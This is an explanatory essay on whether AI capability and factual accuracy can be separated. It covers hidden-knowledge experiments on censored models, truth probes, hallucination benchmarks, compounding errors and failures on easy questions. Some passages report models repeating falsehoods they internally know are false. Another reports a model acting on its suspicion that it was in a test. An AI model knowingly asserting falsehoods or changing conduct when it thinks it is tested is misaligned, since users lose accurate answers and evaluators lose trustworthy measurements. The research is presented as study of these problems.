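The MASK scenarios apply pressure through the prompt, but developers can also apply it through training. Several Chinese companies train their models to censor politically sensitive subjects. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such models retain the facts after this training.

The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They kept the 100 questions that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered least accurately and used 90 of those for the final test. An uncensored model produced a reference list of more than 1,500 facts, and a second model checked it. For a question about how people in China commemorate the Tiananmen protests, for instance, the list included candles and the image of Tank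 Man.

The censored models usually refused, evaded the question or said something false, but they occasionally answered correctly and in detail. It seems unlikely that a model could produce such details by chance if they were not in its training data.

Several methods made true answers more common, including having the model continue a plain text instead of replying as a chatbot, and showing it examples of truthful answers to other questions. The most telling method was further training on honesty in general, with examples unrelated to the censored subjects. Because this training contained no facts about Xinjiang, any true statements the model then made about Xinjiang must have come from knowledge it already had.

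The models could also recognise their own falsehoods. When the researchers asked a censored model to judge whether its own answers were false, it did nearly as well as an uncensored model. It seems fair to infer that the censored model knew what it was denying, as we would infer of a person who denied something in public but marked the denial as false in private.

No method removed all the falsehoods, and some of those that remained may be real ignorance. Casademunt and colleagues also favored questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused, so their results don't show how much knowledge survives censorship in general. They do show that a model can repeat an official falsehood most of the time and still have the facts. Such a falsehood is therefore very weak evidence about the model's ability, though it is evidence about the developer's policy.

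### Looking past the answer

These studies compare some of a model's answers with others. Another approach looks at what produces the answers, and its simplest version uses the probabilities that a model gives to sentences. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf describe, tested grammar with pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence is better often gave worse results than checking which one the model gave a higher probability. Answering a question about grammar is a separate task, and a small model may fail at it even if it uses grammar perfectly well. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that, if the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models at all, their competence is in these probabilities and their performance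 is in their answers to prompts.

Ziv and colleagues reply that a sentence can be probable without being correct. "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" contains a common grammatical mistake, so it may be quite probable as text. The problem is worse for facts. Many people have written that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and a model could give that sentence a high probability but also explain, when asked, why it is false. In that case, the model's answer is a better guide to what it knows than the probability is.

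Probes, the classifiers that read a network's internal activity, partly avoid this problem. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false sentences about some subjects and tested them on a subject left out of training. The probes were right 71% to 83% of the time on average, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Casademunt and colleagues found that probes trained on unrelated statements could detect the censored models' falsehoods.

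In *Inside-Out* (2025), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues compared a model's internal states with its output more directly. They took many candidate answers to each question and measured how often a right answer ranked above a wrong one, first by the probabilities the model gave them and then by the scores from a probe of its internal states. In three open models, the probe did 40% better on average. It sometimes ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

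People also know more than they can report. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) argues that tests that rely on people's descriptions of what they see or hear can underestimate their knowledge. It leaves open whether the same is true of machines.

Critics doubt that probes detect truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann (2023) found that probes like Azaria and Mitchell's failed badly on negated sentences. A probe that had learned only that Paris and France go together would label both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as true. Deception also ranges from plain false statements to strategic omission, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for probes aimed at particular types. Finally, a probe can only show what a network treats as true, and most probes accepted the false facts that Slocum and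 colleagues implanted.

Millière and Rathkopf raise a deeper worry, that researchers can sometimes read information from a network that the network doesn't use. Yetman compares this to a printed map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink the printer had in stock, though nobody uses that information to find their way. To show that a network uses what a probe reads, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the answers change accordingly. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark shifted a model's internal activity along the direction that separated true statements from false ones, and the model then treated false statements as true and true ones as false. The steering experiment on MASK is evidence of the same kind.

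Even so, Gekhman and colleagues' result is an odd defence. If a model cannot produce an answer in 1,000 attempts, the information in its network doesn't help a user or help solve any problem that depends on it. The result shows that the model learned something about the fact, but not that it can answer the question, which Harding and Sharadin's definition requires.

### When is the excuse reasonable?

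A model's defender therefore has many possible excuses for a false answer. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses when to accept such excuses. It starts with a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor had concluded that the student understood arithmetic, but the other results make it seem more likely that the student cheated or memorised answers to questions the tutor reused.

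This is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains all the evidence. Critics of language models reason the same way when they conclude that a model lacks an ability because it solves a problem and then fails at a slight variation of it. Grzankowski and colleagues think this reasoning is legitimate, but that it works only if the failure has no equally good or better explanation that is compatible with the model having the ability.

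Their examples include counting the r's in "strawberry", where the model receives tokens instead of letters. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose that a generally intelligent system able to see the letters would get the count wrong with probability 0.05, and any other system with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is about 0.08, so the error is strong evidence against general intelligence. If seeing only tokens raises the first probability to 0.5, the ratio becomes 0.83, and the error is only weak evidence because a generally intelligent system would be almost as likely to make it.

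They also point to errors that people share. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people often answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Early and smaller language models did the same. Nobody concludes that people can't tell Moses from Noah, because they matched the question to a familiar one and didn't check the name. This explanation needs separate evidence for a model, since a model that answers "two" may have skipped the check or may be unable to check anything. A follow-up question about who built the Ark would help to show which.

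### Would more time change the answer?

Ziv and colleagues object to defending models by separating competence from performance. That separation makes sense for people, since someone who struggles with a nested sentence can usually work it out with more time or a pencil. But according to Ziv and colleagues, nothing in the design or behaviour of current language models suggests that more time or working memory would change how they handle nested sentences or subject-verb agreement. If that is right, the claim that a model could have answered correctly under better conditions has no clear meaning.

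They are right about a model that answers immediately, because it does a fixed amount of computation for each token and waiting longer adds none. But a model that can write out its reasoning gets more computation with every token it writes, and it can store intermediate results in the text. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that models of the usual design cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass and become more powerful as they write more.

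Experiments suggest that a model can give a false answer even when it has the ability to find the right one, because some models do better when they reason for longer. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting the D's in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because R1 had additional training and may have been better at the task. But Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues changed only the length of one model's reasoning, and its scores on hard mathematics and science questions rose as it reasoned for longer.

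Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that doesn't need to write out its reasoning. It runs its internal state through the same layers as many times as the experimenter chooses. One question asked what was too big when someone trying to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars needed larger jars. After a few rounds, the model's top answer was "jars". After more rounds, it changed to the correct answer, "glow sticks". The weights and the question stayed the same, so the early mistake didn't show that the model was unable to solve the problem.

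So the objection fails as a general claim about today's models, but a narrower version may hold. Ziv and colleagues were writing about grammar, and they tested small models without a reasoning stage. To answer them about grammar, someone would have to show that a model has more difficulty with each added level of nesting in a sentence, and that extra computation reduces that specific difficulty.

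Longer reasoning also helps with only some kinds of error. A model can't work out a birthday it never learned, however long it reasons. Letting the censored models reason did not significantly change their honesty. An error that disappears with longer reasoning probably came from too little computation. One that persists may come from missing knowledge, training to deny the fact, or a lack of ability, and further tests are needed to tell which.

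### Keeping the excuse testable

Anyone can explain away any failure by saying that something interfered with the model's ability. If no result could count against that explanation, it is empty, and so is the claim that the model has the ability. Critics make the same mistake if they attribute every success to memorisation. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to overlook people's slips when judging their competence but count models' slips against them. It is fair only if there is evidence that people's and models' slips have different causes.

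A false answer can be excused on the grounds that the model would answer correctly under suitable conditions, but this excuse is empty if the conditions are too generous. A model that guesses a birthday at random 365 times has a 63% chance of being right at least once, and a model given the answer in the prompt will almost certainly get it right. If these conditions counted as suitable, we would have to say that every model knows every birthday.

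A defender of the model should therefore say what interfered and how the model would perform without it. If tokens cause the model to miscount letters, it should count correctly when given the letters separately, and its unrelated mistakes should not change. The help must not contain the answer, and it should not improve a system that lacks the knowledge. The edit to random weights and the honesty training on unrelated subjects are valuable because they address these requirements. The improvement must also hold for new questions, or the model may have learned only to pass that particular test.

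*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) describes a systematic way to find the cause of a wrong answer in models that handle images as well as text. The method breaks a task into steps and measures performance on a step with no help, with correct results for the earlier steps, and with false ones. Suppose a model misjudges which of two companies in a chart grew faster. If it succeeds when given the right figures, it can compare growth rates but had misread the chart. If it still fails, misreading the chart can't be the only problem. Giving it false figures shows whether it detects that they contradict the chart or uses them anyway.

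The same test would have been useful in the Greenland case. The most charitable explanation of ChatGPT's denial is that it treated the screenshot as a possible forgery but could have analysed the crisis well if it had accepted the reports. An evaluator could ask it to suppose that the reports were accurate and then judge its analysis. A good analysis would show that the model knew enough about alliances and diplomacy, but not that it had weighed the news reports well. Liu's column describes no such test, so both the charitable explanation and the view that the model could not understand the crisis remain guesses.

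## Do more capable models make fewer factual errors?

A single false answer rarely shows what a model can do, but comparing many models can show whether more capable ones are usually more accurate. People who call capability and accuracy separable may mean that a very capable model can still state many falsehoods. Or they may mean that the two are uncorrelated across models, so that knowing a model's capability doesn't help predict how often it is wrong.

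It takes much less evidence to show that a highly capable model can be inaccurate than to show that capability and accuracy are uncorrelated. One capable but unreliable model is enough to show that errors don't rule out high capability, but errors are irrelevant only if there is no correlation. Height and weight, for example, are strongly correlated even though some tall people weigh very little. Suppose that 20% of highly capable models are often wrong, compared with 70% of weaker ones (both figures are invented). Frequent errors would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and would lower an undecided observer's confidence that a model is highly capable from 50% to 22%.

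### A stronger model that invented more

In April 2025 OpenAI published test results for o3, then its best reasoning model, beside those for the older and weaker o1. One test, PersonQA, asks about public figures. OpenAI's system card for o3 gave these rates:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more true ones and more false ones. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%, and most of the extra answers o3 gave were false. Answering more questions doesn't account for the whole difference, because o3 also got a larger share of its answers wrong, about 36% compared with about 25% for o1.

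A model that was better at mathematics and programming was worse at stating facts about people, which shows that a more capable model isn't always more accurate. Three models from one developer are far too few to show that capability and accuracy are uncorrelated. The result for o4-mini even suggests a correlation, since this small model had less factual knowledge than o3 and produced more false claims.

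### Scoring knowledge and hallucination separately

The testing firm Artificial Analysis designed a benchmark that keeps the two apart. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One asks which Privy Council case of 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. Another model then grades each answer as correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or not attempted (*a*), which gives three scores:

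- *accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)*
- *hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)*
- *net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)*

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50% sure. A model that declined every question would get a net score of zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested in 2025.

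The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did *not* get right, so it measures what the model does when it lacks the answer. A model that got 99 out of 100 questions right and the last one wrong would have a rate of 100%. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed on the benchmark's original version in autumn 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny open model. It must have declined or partly answered almost every question it didn't get right.

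In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. The leading models on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, were released just before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The table compares two of the leading models with two from 2025. Some entries are calculated from the published scores, and all are rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
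|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but is wrong nearly five times as often. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a hallucination rate of only 4%, but its net score is at most 46, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra led the original version of the test with 44 points, one more than Fable 5.1.

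A newer model can also know more than its predecessor and be more prone to guess. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on the original questions. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 percentage points as shares of all questions, so the net score stayed level. Anthropic reports the same pattern for Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than Mythos 5. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first in Artificial Analysis' general ranking of models while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

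### How much depends on the test

"Hallucination rate" can mean very different things. TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information* reports an August 2025 test in which models summarised short news articles and the testing firm Vectara counted the summaries that included information missing from the original. Between 1.2% and 1.5% of ChatGPT-5's summaries did, compared with 4.2% of Claude Opus 4.1's. On AA-Omniscience a few months later, Claude gave fewer false answers than ChatGPT-5. A model that sticks closely to a text it is given may still guess freely when it has to rely on what it learned in training.

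Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived versions of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the reported hallucination rates had changed. The earlier version listed 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A few hours later, the post listed 2% and 9.4%. OpenAI attributed the changes to fixes that made the numbers its best estimate of the available models' performance. In both versions, Astra hallucinated much less than its weaker predecessor, whereas o3 hallucinated more than o1.

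### Are capability and accuracy correlated?

Jackson and colleagues plotted net scores against a general index of model intelligence and concluded that the index doesn't reliably predict either knowledge or a low hallucination rate. Llama 3.1 405B, an older large open model, did better on AA-Omniscience than newer models such as Kimi K2 Thinking, which beat it on most other tasks. This is the best evidence for the claim that capability and accuracy are uncorrelated, but the two could still be correlated even if the index isn't a reliable predictor. The main text gives examples of mismatches rather than a correlation coefficient. The study also tested mostly strong models, and a correlation looks weaker when all the models compared are near the top of the range.

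Over a wider range, knowledge and capability rise together. Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.87 between training compute and accuracy on claims that models answered without pressure, which is hard to explain if accuracy is unrelated to capability. Artificial Analysis (2026) likewise finds that larger open models usually get more questions right, though this may partly be because they can store more, not because they are more capable. The best net score on the original version of AA-Omniscience rose from 13 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 44 for GPT-6 Astra less than a year later.

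Knowing when to decline is much less closely tied to capability. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro raised the accuracy record by 14 points but had a hallucination rate of 88%, the same as the two Gemini 2.5 models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 came first in accuracy but 15th in avoiding hallucination. Google then cut its models' hallucination rate to 11% with Gemini 4 Carbon, without making them less knowledgeable. A change of that size within a year suggests that developers can largely choose how often a model guesses, as one would expect if guessing results from how they reward answers.

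The choice of capability measure also matters. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, show that models rank differently on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, than on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Some newer measures of capability already include accuracy. Artificial Analysis' general index had no test of factual accuracy in 2025 but included one by July 2026. On Harvey LAB-AA, its version of a legal benchmark, a piece of work fails if it contains one made-up case or other serious factual mistake (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Researchers who now find that more capable models are more accurate have to check that the capability score doesn't include the accuracy score.

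### A famous problem and a voting deadline

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. The paper constructs an operator that doesn't. According to the Spanish mathematics blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, an internal Anthropic model found the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

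A month earlier, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, just before the American midterm elections, 14% of the chatbots' answers about the practical details of voting were wrong or outdated. For Claude, the rate was one in three. Anthropic said part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

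An unreleased Claude model found the counterexample, while public Claude models answered the questions about voting. The two results therefore don't show that one system can be capable but inaccurate, and they certainly don't show that capability and accuracy are uncorrelated. Researchers and proof checkers could also reject a flawed proof before Anthropic published anything, while a voter who asked about a deadline got whatever the chatbot produced. The proof is also one selected success, whereas the 14% figure is an average.

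Claude Fable 5.2 is a fairer example because the same model shows both strength and weakness. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that it solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with looser safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also by Mowshowitz, quotes the findings of a biology exercise in which Mythos 5.2 cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its small variations on existing work were. These are failures of judgment more than false statements, but a researcher who relied on the model's answers would end up with false beliefs about the field.

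### Do errors become more erratic?

An error rate doesn't show whether a model makes the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had models attempt each task, in most cases, at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

*error = bias² + variance*

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the amount by which its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance divided by the total error. At 0, the model always makes the same mistake, and at 1, all its mistakes are erratic. ("Incoherence" here means inconsistency between attempts, not a lack of support among a system's claims.)

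If a yes-or-no question is scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that is right on 90% of attempts has a mean squared error of 0.1, made up of 0.01 for bias² and 0.09 for variance. Its error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance, is therefore 0.9. A model that is right on only 10% of attempts has a mean squared error of 0.9, of which 0.81 is bias², so its error-incoherence is 0.1. The worse model thus scores as less incoherent, and a model that improves from always wrong to sometimes right will score as more incoherent than before.

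Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and other tasks. Errors were more erratic on questions that prompted longer reasoning. Hard questions prompt longer reasoning, so difficulty alone might explain this. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more erratic, although about as accurate as the shorter ones. But when models were instructed to reason for longer, errors became slightly less erratic for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be partly a result of an attempt going badly rather than the cause.

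Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty on a general-knowledge test. Their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions but stayed about as erratic, or became more so, on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. This is roughly what we would expect from the yes-or-no example if larger models start to get hard questions right some of the time. The paper doesn't support the idea that more capable models are simply more erratic, and its largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, is small by the standards of late 2026.

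The distinction between erratic and consistent errors still matters when interpreting benchmark scores. On a data analysis benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five of its attempts. This figure fits two extremes. The model could have made erratic errors, with a 91% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, since 0.91 to the fifth power is about 0.62. Or it could have answered the same 62.5% of questions correctly every time and missed the rest every time. The truth is probably somewhere in between.

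Erratic errors are easier to repair than consistent ones. If a model is right on 70% of independent attempts at a yes-or-no question, the majority of nine attempts is right 90% of the time. If it is right on only 30%, the majority is right 10% of the time, so voting makes the error more likely. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. They also point out that averaging is impractical for actions in the world, which often can't be undone.

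### Do errors compound?

If a task has many steps, a small error rate can ruin it, and accuracy then becomes part of capability. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this argument against language models in talks in 2023. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

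*(1 − e)ⁿ*

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that the problem couldn't be fixed without a major redesign. The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a project. At 99% per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and permanent. The last assumption matters most. If a system makes an error on one step in 100 but repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and 100 steps succeed 90% of the time. Reasoning models often write down a wrong intermediate result, detect the error and start again. The formula would count these attempts as failures at the first wrong token. For a model that writes 10,000 tokens per answer and is right nine times in ten, the formula implies a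 lasting error only about once in 95,000 tokens.

Current systems finish far longer tasks than LeCun's argument implies they could. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model works on loosely defined engineering problems for days, coordinates more than a thousand subagents and flags results that don't reproduce. A team of 1,000 agents formalised the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. According to a report by the evaluation group METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, Mythos 5.2 solves a clear majority of a set of research tasks that each represent about a month of unpublished academic work. LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but his conclusion that errors would make such models fail at long tasks has not held up.

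These successes come mostly from work that has a way to detect mistakes. For example, a proof checker rejects an invalid step, and a program that doesn't run produces an error message. METR describes Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 specifically "on verifiable tasks". Progress has been slower on work without such checks. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, Fable 5.2 scored 7.2%, up from 6.4% for the best earlier Claude model, and Astra scored 8.6%. If an assignment has to meet every requirement to pass, a model can have a low pass rate without a high error rate. A system that met each of 50 independent requirements 95% of the time would pass fewer than 8% of its assignments.

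Fable 5.2 also did poorly on Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business. Andon Labs, which runs the test, says that the model mistook supplier failures and customer complaints for traps designed to test it, placed small orders without bulk discounts and paid 40% more for its stock. The model was right that it was in a test, but it applied this suspicion to one decision after another and got no error message showing that this was a mistake.

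Because errors compound, a small gain in reliability can also produce a large gain in capability. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. If each project had 100 equally risky steps, that improvement would require the rate of lasting errors to fall only from 1.7% to 0.9% per step. In *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that unreliability might hold AI back for years or might be the last obstacle before a sudden jump in what it can do.

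If errors on factual questions compound in long tasks, models that make fewer of them should do better at such tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon fits this prediction. It gave far fewer false answers than Fable 5.1 on AA-Omniscience, and in Anthropic's own comparison it also scored higher on business workflows (53.9% against 31.4%) and on two programming benchmarks. But the two models differ in many other ways, and AA-Omniscience measures only how often a model is wrong when answering from memory. During a task, a model can look up facts, and an error about a fact that no later step uses can't affect the result. Success in a long project depends just as much on the share of errors the model catches, which a test of single answers without tools doesn't measure.

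## Which errors say the most about general intelligence?

An error rate gives a wrong birthday and a botched sum the same weight, although they reveal very different things about a model. Judged by their likelihood ratios, with a system that has absorbed the same text but can't cope with unfamiliar tasks as the rival, the main kinds of error seem to rank as follows, from the weakest evidence against general intelligence to the strongest:

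1. Getting an obscure detail wrong
2. Failing an easy question while passing hard ones
3. Changing the answer when only the wording changes
4. Explaining a concept correctly and then misapplying it
5. Failing to distinguish good corrections from bad ones

Ranking these errors is a matter of judgment, and their frequency also matters. A model that constantly fails easy questions looks worse than one that misapplied a concept once.

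Nobody can work out obscure details such as birthdays, so getting them wrong is usually weak evidence against a model's general intelligence. Some wrong answers are still worse than others. If a village had 312 inhabitants in 1891, an answer of 450 is almost no evidence. An answer of two million is stronger evidence, because anyone who understands the word "village" should know that it's wrong.

### Failing easy questions while passing hard ones

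Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has made the best-known argument from this kind of error. In an August 2025 podcast interview, he said that an average person shouldn't be able to find a trivial flaw in a generally intelligent system so easily. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Asianet Newsable (2026), he said that today's systems can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still get elementary maths wrong "if you pose the question in a certain way". He added that "a true general intelligence system shouldn't have that kind of jaggedness", and that human maths experts don't fail easy problems.

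Strong mathematicians do occasionally make elementary mistakes. According to a well-known story, someone asked Alexander Grothendieck, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century, for an example of a prime number, and he suggested 57, which is 3 × 19. Hassabis's argument is stronger for recurring failures. A person who regularly got elementary sums wrong would never reach the olympiad, because people build advanced mathematics on elementary mathematics, but a model may not have learned them in that order.

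Test theory, the branch of psychology that deals with designing and scoring exams, has ways to measure how odd such a pattern is. Suppose Ann and Ben take a test of five questions, arranged from easiest to hardest. Ann gets the three easiest right and Ben the three hardest, so both score three. One simple measure counts the pairs of questions in which a person failed the easier one but passed the harder one. Ann has none and Ben has six, the most possible with his score. Another approach uses the Rasch model, in which a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

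*1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))*

If the difficulties are one unit apart, a person of any ability is about 400 times as likely to produce Ann's pattern as Ben's.

Ben may have copied the hard answers, seen them in advance or rushed through the easy questions. An examiner would therefore conclude only that his score can't be interpreted in the same way as Ann's, not that he is unintelligent. Similarly, if a language model gets hard questions right and easy ones wrong, that is first of all a reason to distrust its total score, including the credit for the hard questions. The method also ranks questions by how hard the test-takers found them. If most of them had been like Ben, the questions he failed would have counted as the hard ones.

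Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a related argument in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). A person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar tasks, but she says this doesn't hold in "the jagged landscape of AI". She writes that AI systems also make bizarre and unpredictable mistakes, such as confidently summarising books that don't exist. She concludes that if these systems have internal models of the world, those models are unlike ours. Her conclusion is weaker than Hassabis's, since a system could be unlike us and still be generally intelligent.

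A 2024 study in Nature by Lexin Zhou and colleagues suggests that the errors are at least partly predictable. It compared the questions people find hard with those that models get wrong. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), the researchers first asked 189 people from the United States and Britain to judge how hard questions were in areas such as simple arithmetic, geography, science and rearranging letters into words. They then gave models the same questions in many wordings.

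Zhou and colleagues found that models did better on questions people considered easy, but still made mistakes at every level of difficulty. Larger and more heavily trained models declined fewer questions than early ones and gave more plausible but wrong answers. The newest model they tested was GPT-4, so the error rates are out of date. Still, the finding that human difficulty partly predicts a model's difficulty counts against the claim that the errors are random.

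### Changing the answer when only the wording changes

Errors that appear only when a question is posed "in a certain way," as Hassabis put it, are more informative. If a model solves a problem but fails when the same problem is reworded, the failure also makes the earlier success weaker evidence of general intelligence. The model may have matched the first version to something in its training text, which a system that can't handle unfamiliar tasks could also do.

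Mitchell's example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant remarks to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but a misled model subtracts the five smaller kiwis and gets 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

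Children make similar mistakes. Around 1980, French researchers told 97 primary school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them calculated an age from the numbers. They presumably assumed that every number in a school problem is there for a reason, and a model trained on thousands of school problems could easily pick up the same habit. Nobody concluded that the children lacked general intelligence, though their teachers had good reason to doubt that they understood what the sums were for.

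Wording affects adults as well. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Of those told that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with 22% of those told that 400 would die under it. But that question has no agreed right answer, and it isn't a sum the participants had just done correctly.

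*From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025), a study of standardised English tests, found that the performance of people and models varied for different reasons. People's mistakes depended mainly on what they had studied, how tired they were and which strategies they preferred. The same model could switch between right and wrong answers when the instructions, the order of the options or a distracting detail changed. People also reread questions and checked whether their answers made sense more often than models did.

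### How reliable are the best models on easy questions?

The most thorough recent test of this is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google published in November. It has 544 questions that most people can answer, and its name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. In one question, the test-taker counts the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, they name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

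The researchers began with posts on social media that made fun of models' elementary mistakes. They used these, along with other published failures and simple exam questions, to work out a list of 23 basic abilities, and then wrote new questions for each. A question had to meet three conditions:

- It tested only one ability.
- At least one of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four tries.
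- It was simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and so easy that a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

This produced 321 candidates. The final exam covers 20 of the abilities and has 136 families of questions, each with an original and three variants. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Under the strictest rule, a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four tries each, so it fails if it makes one mistake in 16 answers. The models could not search the web or run code.

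Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and when one success in four tries was enough, they solved every family. Under the strictest rule, they passed only 85.8% of families on average. Faisal gives some of the individual scores:

| Model | Families passed under the strictest rule |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% |
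| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% |
| Weakest model tested | 18.6% |

The best models can therefore do these tasks but don't do them every time. Their errors are also unevenly distributed. Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If each answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, it would have given 16 right answers in a row only 70% of the time, but it did so 92.4% of the time. Its mistakes must therefore cluster in a small number of families, which suggests a few specific weaknesses rather than a general tendency to make mistakes.

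One of those weaknesses is probably visual perception, which accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that misjudging a position, direction or path in an image made up 31% of the errors and miscounting objects 23%, and that 316 of the 544 questions include a picture. Longer reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text. A mathematician without her glasses may also miscount mugs, but that wouldn't be evidence against her mathematical ability. If visual errors make up the same share of mistakes for the five best models as for the rest, those five got only about one answer in a hundred wrong for other reasons.

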